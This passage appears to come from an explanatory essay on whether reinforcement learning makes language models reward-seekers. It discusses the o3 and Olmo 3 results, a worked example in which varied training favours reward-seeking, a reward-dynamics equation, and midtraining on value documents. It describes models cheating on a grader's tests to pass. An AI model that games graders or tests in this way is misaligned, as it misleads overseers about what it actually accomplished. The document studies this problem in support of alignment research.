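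The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results do not show how the released model would behave. They also come from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, using the versions its developers published from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same increase in reward-seeking. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for reward-seeking to emerge, or the effect may depend on how developers design the tasks. The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

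### What does varied training select for?

In CoinRun, the researchers could move the coin so that running to the right no longer earned reward. They cannot discourage reward-seeking in the same way, because every training task reinforces earning reward. Adding tasks can penalise a model that misjudges what the grader rewards, but a model that judges this correctly will score well on all of them.

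More variety could even make the problem worse. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In a simpler model described in *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

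Suppose, for example, that 100 rounds of successful practice make a strategy ten times as common relative to the model's original behaviour. A trick that works in only one environment starts at a relative frequency of 0.01, and reward-seeking starts at 0.0001. After 400 rounds in one environment, both have grown 10,000-fold, to 100 and 1, so the trick is still 100 times as common. If the 400 rounds are instead split equally among four environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only 100 rounds and reaches 0.1. Reward-seeking benefits from all 400 rounds and reaches 1, which makes it ten times as common as each environment's trick.

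The example assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others. It also leaves out a competing general strategy, trying to do what the developers intend, which would benefit from varied training in the same way. Broad training therefore favours aims that fit all of it over tricks that fit only part, but it does not by itself favour the intended aim over reward-seeking.

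An equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the difficulty clearer. It describes how fast the average reward R rises in reinforcement learning:

dR/dt = κησ_R

Here κη is a constant fitted to one training run, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of answers compared in training. The equation's predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79 across 318 runs. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, σ_R is zero and the group provides no pressure to change. So if half the answers come from trying to help and half from trying to please the grader, and all of them earn full marks, the rewards favor neither half.

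When the grader makes mistakes, a model that tries to satisfy it usually earns more reward than one that tries to do the task as intended. Suppose a grader checks a program only with a set of tests, and the program can pass them by cheating. A model that tries to write a working program will sometimes fail, while one that tries to satisfy the grader can cheat and pass. Better graders reduce this advantage. They can also reward honest admissions of failure, but a reward-seeking model can learn to make those admissions too.

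If reinforcement learning cannot separate the two aims, the result may depend on which was more common at the start. The Beam report found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favoured it both helped to predict its frequency afterwards, though some frequencies changed dramatically. This suggests a more limited version of Millidge's claim about pretraining, in which human text need not guarantee good aims but could help by making them more common than reward-seeking when reinforcement learning begins.

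Developers can try to add to that head start. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models and, before alignment fine-tuning, trained them on documents that discuss the intended values and the reasons for them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then learn different values depending on which documents they had been trained on, so the same examples of good conduct were compatible with more than one set of values. The method also substantially reduced misconduct by agents.

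OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI affected a model's conduct in tests that resembled the documents, but the effect shrank as the tests became less similar. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the model scored about the same whichever documents it was trained on.
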